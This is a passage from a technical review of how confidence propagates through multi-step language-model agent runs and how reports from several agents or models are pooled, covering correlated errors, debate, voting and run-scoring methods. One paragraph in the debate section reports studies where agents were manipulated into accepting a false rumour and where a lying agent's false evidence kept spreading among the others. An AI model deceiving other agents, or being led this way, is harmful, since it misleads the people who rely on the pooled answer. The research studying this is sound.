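Steps can be statistically dependent even if none of them affects the next. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a success rate of 99% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 81%. An agent that can't tell them apart and always states 0.90 is calibrated at each step. Over twenty steps, the product of its stated confidences is 12%, but 42% of runs succeed, because about 82% of the easy runs and 1% of the hard ones do. The chance that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps did, rises from 0.90 at the first step to 0.99 at the twentieth, because nearly all the runs still free of errors by then are easy ones. An agent that recognised the difficulty and stated 0.99 or 0.81 accordingly would get the right product for both kinds of task.

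### How large the two errors are

To measure both errors, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions were school mathematics problems and trivia. The model answered the four questions either in one shared context or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. Its stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, far above its accuracy.

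| Questions and context | Step accuracy | ECE of the steps | Chains that succeeded | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared | 78.2% | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 |
| Mathematics, separate | 79.2% | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Trivia, shared | 74.0% | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 |
| Trivia, separate | 73.0% | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 |

Multiplying the steps' confidences turned calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step into errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole run. Only the mathematics questions in a shared context showed any dependence between steps, with a correlation of 0.089 between errors at different steps. For those questions, the steps' average success rates multiplied to 0.372, the true success rate for the run was 0.420, and the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, and dependence offset only 0.048 of that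 by raising the true success rate.

The evidence for even this much dependence is weak, because the dependence appeared in only one of four comparisons, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.16. A simple regression that did not model dependence, and used only summary figures such as the mean and minimum confidence, cut the run errors to between 0.04 and 0.18. For a chain like this, correcting the step confidences matters much more than modelling how the steps interact.

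Those questions were deliberately unrelated, but an agent's later steps use the results of earlier ones. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan to the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the average step rates over the first 20 steps was 0.490, but the actual rate of completing all 20 without an error was 0.622. At 50 steps the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low, as expected under positive dependence. The bound on the gap was 0.233 at step 20, fairly close to the actual gap of 0.132, but by step 50 it had grown to 0.757, too loose to be of much use.

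Some of this dependence came from differences in difficulty between games. The correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps was 0.079 over all games, but only 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same game. The within-game correlation rose to 0.395 when a step counted as correct only if it brought the agent closer to the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two within-game correlations were 0.021, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.265. A correlation between steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how step success was defined.

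The running product of step confidences can rank runs usefully even when it is wrong as a probability. For Qwen3.5-9B, it had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the agent's own forecast of success and 0.76 for the step counter. Each confidence below 1 lowers the product, so much of its ranking ability here may simply reflect the number of steps.

### What recovery does to the rule

Under the product rule, one failed step makes the whole run fail, but an agent can often retry a search or fix code that fails a test. Suppose each of twenty steps fails 10% of the time and the agent repairs 80% of the failures without affecting later steps. Then only 2% of steps remain failed, and the run succeeds 67% of the time instead of 12%.

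Multiplying confidences also penalises checking. If the water agent compared its total with another page of the report, at a confidence of 97%, the product for the run would fall from 85% to 82%, even though the comparison might catch a mistake. In MYCIN's serial formula, too, an extra rule in the chain could only weaken the conclusion.

Agents can recover from errors, but not always in time to complete the task. Most ALFWorld runs with an error got back on track, yet few succeeded. Runs whose first error came early were no more likely to succeed than those whose first error came later, even though they had more steps left. Only 3% of Qwen's runs with an early first error succeeded, and only 6% of Llama's.

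In the same runs, step errors and failure were only loosely connected. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 201 contained an error, and about 20 of those still succeeded. Roughly 70 of the other runs failed without any step that counted as an error, presumably because the agent used up its 50 steps on harmless but unhelpful actions. The true rate of 0.622 at step 20 therefore reflects only whether steps were free of errors, and even an exact product of survival factors would not give the probability of finishing the chore.

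Recovery also requires some sign that something has gone wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number ledger records sent one per message. Around step 100, Serval changed the model's latest answer in its history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Those reminders came from a program that had the correct count, which an ordinary agent would not have. Without reminders, one slip made every later count wrong, so treating those counts as separate failures would greatly exaggerate the number of mistakes.

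### Whether earlier errors cause later ones

Errors can spread when a wrong total passes from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues tested whether having past errors in its input also makes a model less accurate. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

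Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. Models that reason before they answer were unaffected by past mistakes, so the effect may be weaker in agents built on them.

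These two causes of decline bias the product rule in opposite directions. If errors cause more errors, steps that follow only correct steps are more accurate than the average step, so multiplying average rates underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. If accuracy falls only because the run gets longer, a rate measured on short runs is too high for long ones, so multiplying it overestimates that chance.

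Serval's ledger task shows that one agent's steps can also have different failure rates. The model had to number each record, add two numbers and recognise any code it had already seen. Over 400 steps, it made no counting errors in 8,000 lines, and its error rate on the other routine processing, including the addition, stayed near 0.4% per step. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

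Much of that rise came from the task getting harder, because codes could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run. For gaps of 5 or 40 steps, which occurred in both halves, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. However, it reported new codes as old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Adding a block of irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the addition. A success rate measured for one kind of step, or with one prompt, may therefore be wrong for the rest of the run.

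### Constant and changing failure rates

If the failure rate per step is constant, short tests can predict long runs. A 32-step run is four times as long as an 8-step run, so its success rate is the shorter run's rate raised to the fourth power. A 97% success rate at 8 steps becomes 89% at 32, and 92% becomes 72%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested nine models, warns that a pass at a benchmark's usual length reveals almost nothing about performance twenty steps later. That is too pessimistic if the rate is constant and well measured, but a small test can't reliably distinguish 97% from 92%.

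*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared this prediction with 23,392 runs of ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was only 22.2%. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is better than the predicted 34% (the fourth power of 76.3%). Averaging over unequal models accounts for part of that difference.

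The paper attributes the faster declines to positive correlation between errors at different steps. As evidence, it reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. But positive correlation makes success more likely than the product of the average rates, so it doesn't explain the declines well. Mistakes in later subtasks also can't cause a failure in the first, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

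The length of a task can also be measured by how long it takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length squares the probability of success. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be 0.32 of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the half-life was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

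In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. It stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks, the two models predict:

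| Length of the task for a human | Success with a constant rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |

The two models differ most at very high success rates. With a constant rate, this agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, but with k = 0.6 it would do so only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a task length for 99% success about twenty times as long, so Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain.

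The falling failure rate may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the failure rate among surviving runs dropped from 10% at the first step to about 1% at the twentieth, although each task's rate stayed constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither METR's kind of curve nor the Weibull curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

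Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the example, two runs of the same 20-step task have a 33% chance of both succeeding, which is also the success rate of a single run on 40-step tasks. The two rates match whenever each task's failure rate is constant from step to step. If the failure rate rises during a task, the single run with the matching success rate is less than twice as long, and if it falls, that run is more than twice as long.

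Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no falling rate in any of the main analyses. In the older data, the results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches to avoid temporary faults that runs in the same batch might share. In the newer data, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on.

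The test assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even if both assumptions hold, the result could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or that tasks that take humans longer are disproportionately harder for agents. To tell which, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

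## Combining several reports about the same claim

Suppose two agents each report that a claim has an 80% chance of being true. How confident a reader of both reports should be depends on the probability each agent assigned to the claim before seeing any evidence, and on whether they saw the same evidence.

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If both agents started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, each one's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4. If they started at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence lowered their belief and had a likelihood ratio of 4/9. When the agents' evidence is conditionally independent, the ratios multiply:

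prior of 50%: 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 94%

prior of 90%: 9 × 4/9 × 4/9 = 16/9, a probability of 64%

With the 90% prior, both agents still rate the claim as probably true, but each has found separate evidence against it, so the combined probability is lower than either agent's. If the agents read the same page, the second report adds no evidence, and the combined probability is 80% with either prior.

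Entering 0.8 twice into MYCIN's formula for parallel combination gives the same result in all three situations:

0.8 + 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.96

Part of the error comes from entering a belief where the formula needs a change in belief. Under Heckerman's definition, a likelihood ratio of 4 corresponds to a certainty factor (CF) of 0.75. Two of these combine to 0.94, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16 and gives the right answer. For the 90% prior, each report has a CF of −0.56, and the formula again gives the right answer. But we can't tell from the two numbers, however we convert them, that both agents read the same page.

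### Double counting

Heckerman illustrates this with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Someone hears from radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died, and their belief in the claim rises sharply. They then learn that all three reports came from one telephone interview, so their belief should fall. The CF model combines the reports the same way whether or not they share a source. If each report has a CF of 0.5, the three combine to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, although together they may be no stronger evidence than the single interview.

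A rule writer who knew about the interview could add it as an intermediate conclusion. The three reports would then support "someone said this in an interview", and a single rule with a CF of 0.5 would use that conclusion as evidence for the deaths. The final CF could not exceed 0.5, however many outlets repeated the story. But the same three outlets may share a source one day and have separate sources the next, and the rule writer can't know which in advance.

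The formula can also give too low a value. If two newspapers never print the same false claim, any claim they both print must be true, but the formula combines two CFs of 0.5 into only 0.75.

### Many weak reports

With n rules that each have a CF of c, the combined CF is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. If each rule has a CF of 0.1, ten rules give 0.65, 22 give 0.90 and 44 give 0.99. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Mitch Model first noticed how fast the total approaches 1 when he was considering CFs for another program. MYCIN's builders thought of adding damping factors but never did, because the problem did not become serious in infectious diseases.

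They also wrote that PROSPECTOR avoided the problem because a likelihood ratio has no upper limit, but likelihood ratios and CFs differ only in scale. Under Heckerman's definition, a CF of 0.1 is a likelihood ratio of 1.11, and 22 of those multiply to about 10, which is a CF of 0.90. Both programs therefore produce the same result from 22 such pieces of evidence. That result is correct if the pieces are conditionally independent, but if they are copies of one weak report, the ratio should stay at 1.11.

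### What each way of pooling assumes

Averaging two reports of 80% gives 80%, which is right if the agents saw the same evidence. Multiplying their odds (or, equivalently, adding their log-odds) gives 94%, which is right if their evidence was separate and the prior was 50%. A majority vote ignores the confidences. Condorcet showed in his jury theorem of 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each is right more than half the time and they err independently.

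The choice of formula also matters when reports conflict. Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, compares several ways of setting support of a = 0.7 against opposition of b = 0.4:

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, as in the original MYCIN | a − b | 0.30 |
| Support without opposition, if the two are independent | a(1 − b) | 0.42 |
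| MYCIN's revised formula | (a − b) / (1 − b) | 0.50 |
| Normalized difference | (a − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] | 0.56 |
| Dempster–Shafer | a(1 − b) / (1 − ab) | 0.58 |
| Average | (a + 1 − b) / 2 | 0.65 |

Tammet warns that averaging and subtraction measure different quantities. Averaging treats 0.4 against the claim as 0.6 in its favour. Subtraction gives the smallest possible probability that the support holds and the opposition does not, given only the two numbers. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported "0.5" unless they know which formula produced it.

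### How often different models make the same mistake

People often hope to get independent reports by asking several language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make independent errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

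Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though they have no publicly stated connection.

Models can make the same mistake because a wrong option is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but you couldn't tell which one from the vote.

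Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the formula is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had been independent.

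Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the judges shared. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing models from different companies helped little, as each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors consisted of models from different companies. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this test and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two similar tests. However, a user would need known answers to identify that judge.

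### Repeated samples of one model

Repeated samples of one model often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computer science course had collected, 50 per question for each model. On a set of hard four-option science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. If the samples had been independent evidence, that much agreement would have made the answer almost certain.

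The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed with each other less often. They reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the model was wrong in 36% of those. Both models are from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Agreement predicted correctness to some extent in every test, but Ding concludes that it is not good enough to use as a confidence score by itself.

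Shared errors also limit how far voting can reduce mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) considers a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between samples. Suppose all the samples succeed or fail together in 12% of cases and are independent otherwise. Voting can then remove the independent failures, but a failure rate of 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%, will remain however many samples vote. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation could leave up to 3.1%.

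### Debate and votes weighted by confidence

In a debate, agents read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, which can correct mistakes but also makes the final reports less independent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read the other's reasoning and answered again. The table shows the change in F1, an accuracy measure, compared with the better model answering alone:

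| Method | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | VAST (stance of a text) | EZStance (stance of a text) | HatEval (hate speech) | MMLU (college exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Weighted vote of first and second answers | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |

Constant debate helped only on the exam questions, where the right answer is least open to interpretation. The weighted vote avoided the large losses. It used the models' stated confidences, with weights fitted to other questions.

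*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, an agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall after it reads the others' answers, but the expected change is zero. An agent that gives the right answer a probability of 60% may end one debate at 80% or 40%, but its average over many debates stays at 60%. Any gain in accuracy must come from the final vote. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and an agent that brings a new document or a checkable proof could well improve the others' beliefs.

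Debate also affects how much confidence to place in the joint answer. Elahi and colleagues first calibrated each model's confidence, then combined two agreeing answers by adding their log-odds. The results were overconfident, so they added a discount, w:

combined log-odds = w × (log-odds of agent 1 + log-odds of agent 2)

A w of 1 treats the reports as independent, so two reports of 80% combine to give 94%. A w of 0.5 gives 80%, as if the second report added nothing. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would give 86%. For the paper's main method with stated confidence, this discount reduced the expected calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063 without changing any answers. Some of the discount may correct a different bias, because the method replaces an agent's first answer only if the agent's confidence rises enough during the debate, which favours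 answers that the agent has come to overrate.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if more confident agents are more likely to be right. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting by calibrated confidence worked slightly better than weighting by raw confidence or not weighting at all. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing agents knew more. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that agents may also ignore each other's confidence, and proposes training them to use it.

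Agents that discuss the same material can produce Heckerman's Chernobyl problem by themselves. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed whose true items suggested a false rumour. More than half of the group decisions accepted the rumour, whether they were made by majority vote or by a judge who reviewed the agents' reports and had access to the original material. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents that each held part of the evidence could work out the facts together. But if an agent with a key piece lied, the others often kept repeating the false evidence after the liar left.

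### Voting at every step of a long run

Voting can work very well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, prompted GPT-4.1 mini separately for each move, giving it only the current position, the previous move and a written strategy. It sampled answers until one led every other by k votes.

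If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then:

P(step is right) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

This is the same calculation as adding log-odds. Each vote has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), so a lead of k votes multiplies the odds by that ratio k times. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a million-move run without voting has practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three and completed every move without an error.

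To check whether errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 steps twice before the full run, and no step had an error both times. In the full run, when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence predicted. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

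The method failed on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in *LEAD* (2026). Most steps were easy, but on a few hard ones the model kept choosing the same wrong move, so extra votes did not help. Under the formula, if the right move has a probability of 40% and one wrong move has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. LEAD did better by having the model look several moves ahead, which gave it new information about each move's consequences.

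### Tracing sources and measuring dependence

The most direct way to avoid double counting is to count sources instead of reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calls the original pieces of evidence "evidence roots". In its simulation, pooling reports as if they were independent quickly became less accurate as more reports came from a single root. The simulation built in this dependence, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is among real agents.

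Tammet's program, GK, which searches for proofs using uncertain facts and rules, tracks shared evidence exactly in simple cases. Say two proofs of a conclusion both rely on a document that is authentic with probability 0.7. One also needs a rule that holds with probability 0.9, and the other needs a separate rule that holds with probability 0.8. The proofs have probabilities of 0.63 and 0.56, which MYCIN's formula would combine into 0.84. Counting the document once gives:

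0.7 × (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72) = 0.69

The first result can't be right, because the probability that at least one proof holds can't exceed 0.7, the probability that the document is authentic. GK can avoid this mistake because it records the premises behind each proof. Agents usually pass on much less, although *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests that their summaries could record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections the agent added. If several agents reported that a city uses 212 litres of water per resident, a program could then group those reports that were based on the utility's annual report.

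Such records would reveal a shared document but not a misconception that several models acquired in training. To find such a misconception, developers have to test the models on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated samples, which could help in choosing a pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses the dependence between judges' errors to filter a panel. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of dependence to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted losses on new items, and the paper used it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

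Measuring the dependence between reports improves the confidence estimate for the pooled answer more than it improves the answer itself. The discount that Elahi and colleagues fitted roughly halved the calibration error but left every answer unchanged. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another. A second agent that checks a different source is therefore likely to help more than several more agents that vote on the same page.

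## Methods that score a whole run from its steps

The product rule estimates the probability that every step succeeded, which can differ from the probability that the run succeeded. Many researchers therefore compute a score for the whole run from signals at its steps, such as stated confidences or token probabilities, and test how well the score predicts the outcome. A few of these methods output a probability of success. Most only rank runs, so a run that scores 0.3 is ranked as riskier than one that scores 0.2, but the scores aren't probabilities of failure.

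### Last step, weakest step and average

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines three summaries of a run's confidences: the last, the lowest and the average. Suppose the water agent chooses a definition of water use (60% confidence), searches (95%), picks a document (90%), reads the total (95%), finds the population (97%) and divides (99%). Another agent states 85% at each of its six steps.

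| Summary | Water agent | Agent at 85% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The water agent's run is the riskier of the two by the minimum, but the safer by the other summaries. Confidence in the last step is a good guide only if it already includes the agent's earlier doubts, and confidence in a division doesn't. The minimum, which MYCIN used for conditions joined by "and", doesn't reflect how many other steps were doubtful. Routine steps can hide a bad one in the mean. For example, six more steps at 99% would raise the water agent's mean to 0.94. The geometric mean ranks runs of equal length in the same order as the product, but removes the penalty for length. None of these numbers is a probability of success until someone has checked it against outcomes.

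### SAUP's weighted steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. Writing Uᵢ for the uncertainty of step i, Wᵢ for its weight and N for the number of steps, the score is a weighted root mean square:

U = √[(1/N) × Σ(Wᵢ × Uᵢ)²]

The uncertainty of a step is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. The weight comes from two distances in meaning, between the original question and the run so far, and between the agent's action and the result it got back. The simplest version adds the two distances. The main version feeds them to a hidden Markov model, which estimates whether the run is on course, moderately off course or far off course. People have to label example runs to train this model. The paper mentions an extra term "for numerical stability" that the formula doesn't show.

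Squaring makes one very doubtful step count for more than several slightly doubtful ones. If each step's uncertainty is −ln(confidence) and all weights are 1, the water agent scores 0.22 and the other agent 0.16, so the water agent now ranks as riskier. Lowering the weight of its first step to 0.5 cuts its score to 0.12 and reverses the order. The method only ranks runs, and the ranking depends heavily on the weights, which no probability model determines.

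Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions that the agents could research online. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.63 |
| Mean of the steps | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.67 |
| Root mean square, weights from distances | 0.73 |
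| Root mean square, trained weights | 0.74 |

Using all the steps helped a little and weighting them helped more, but hand-labelling added almost nothing to the plain distances. About three-quarters of the gain from using trained weights instead of equal weights came from one dataset, StrategyQA. The gain on the other two averaged 0.03.

### Whether weighting beats plain summaries

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the same idea in August 2026 on agents that use tools over many turns. Their tasks were function-calling problems from BFCL-v4 and simulated customer service for an airline, a phone company and a shop from τ²-bench. They took the probability of the agent's action at each turn and summarised it in several ways. The table averages the AUROC over their five models:

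| Summary | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Last turn | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

No summary did well everywhere, and results varied more across individual models and tasks than the averages show. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean had an AUROC of 0.73 and the first turn 0.23. With the score corrected for action length, the minimum reached 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where runs with riskier scores succeeded more often.

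Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted SAUP's formula. On the three customer-service datasets, root mean square with equal weights averaged 0.426. The four weighted versions averaged between 0.426 and 0.434, so weighting made almost no difference. All five did worse than the last turn's probability, which scored 0.53. The test did not reproduce SAUP exactly, because the recorded runs had no separate reasoning text and no labels for training the weights. The datasets had only 50 to 200 tasks each, so many differences between methods could be due to chance.

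Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a better result with their own reimplementation of SAUP in *From Sequence to Structure*. It averaged 0.67 over six open models and three benchmarks, compared with 0.64 for either of two plain token-probability scores. They did not test the same formula with equal weights, so the gain may not come from the weighting. On the evidence so far, weighting can help when agents research questions, but it may not help on a new kind of task.

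Asking the model to judge its own run was the best low-compute method in most of Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, but its performance varied by task and model. The probability of the token "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 across models on BFCL-v4 and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

### UProp's split between new and inherited doubt

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into two parts using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a decision y at step t on task x:

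H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | earlier decisions, x) + information shared with the earlier decisions

They call the first part intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Suppose the water agent is equally likely to choose either of two definitions, and then always picks the matching report. Before the run, its choice of report has an entropy of one bit, the same as a coin toss. Once it has chosen a definition, the report is certain, so the intrinsic part is zero and the extrinsic part is one bit. A score based only on the second step's intrinsic uncertainty would leave out the extrinsic part.

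To estimate both parts, UProp samples several possible decisions at each step and follows one of them until the run ends, choosing from new samples at every step. It repeats this for more runs. The extrinsic estimate depends on how far the alternatives at earlier steps were from the decision the agent followed. It doesn't depend on whether the later decision used the earlier one, so an unrelated earlier choice can add to the estimate even though the two decisions share no information.

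There is also a problem with adding the two parts over all the steps. In the example, the whole run has an entropy of one bit, because the report follows from the definition. UProp's sum is two bits, because it counts the doubt about the definition again at the second step. The method then divides by a correction for run length. With Iₜ for the intrinsic part and Eₜ for the extrinsic part, the score for one sampled run can be rewritten as a weighted average:

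score = Σ(wₜ × Iₜ) / Σwₜ, where wₜ = 1 + Eₜ/Iₜ

Inherited doubt therefore affects the score only through the weights, and it can lower the score. If the choice of report has an intrinsic part of 0.01 bits and an extrinsic part of 0.99, the weights are 1 and 100. The score is then 2/101, or about 0.02 bits, so a coin toss is scored as almost certain.

The score may still rank real runs well, since few are that extreme. Duan and colleagues report that its AUROC on question-answering and operating-system tasks is 2.3% to 11% higher than that of methods built for single answers. UProp's output is a ranking, like SAUP's, and computing it also requires token probabilities and many samples per step.

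### Scores built from warning signs

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that a few bad moments cause most failures, such as an agent repeating itself or misreading a tool's output. Their score takes the largest of several warning signs at each step. It then combines the average of the worst steps with the single worst step:

score = (1 − w) × (mean of the worst steps) + w × (worst step)

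The designers choose a weight for each warning sign, a weight for the worst steps, and how many steps count as the worst. Tayebati and colleagues prove that the score can bound the chance of failure, but the bound contains unknown constants, so in practice the score only ranks runs.

RUPA, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, links each step to earlier steps that it may depend on. It finds the links by comparing texts and by looking for cues such as "therefore", "instead" or an error message. The risk of a step is its own uncertainty plus an inherited part:

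risk = own uncertainty + 0.7 × (average risk of linked steps) + 0.3 × (average risk of all earlier steps)

Both averages give more weight to recent steps. The first also weights each link by its kind, with preset strengths of 0.95 for repeating an earlier action, 0.85 for reacting to an error and 0.35 for simply coming next. RUPA adjusts these strengths using unlabelled runs, and adds a penalty if a step seems unrelated to the task. Because each step adds its own uncertainty to an average of earlier risks, risk tends to rise as a run gets longer, even if every step is equally uncertain. A useful check can therefore raise the risk score, just as it lowers the product of confidences.

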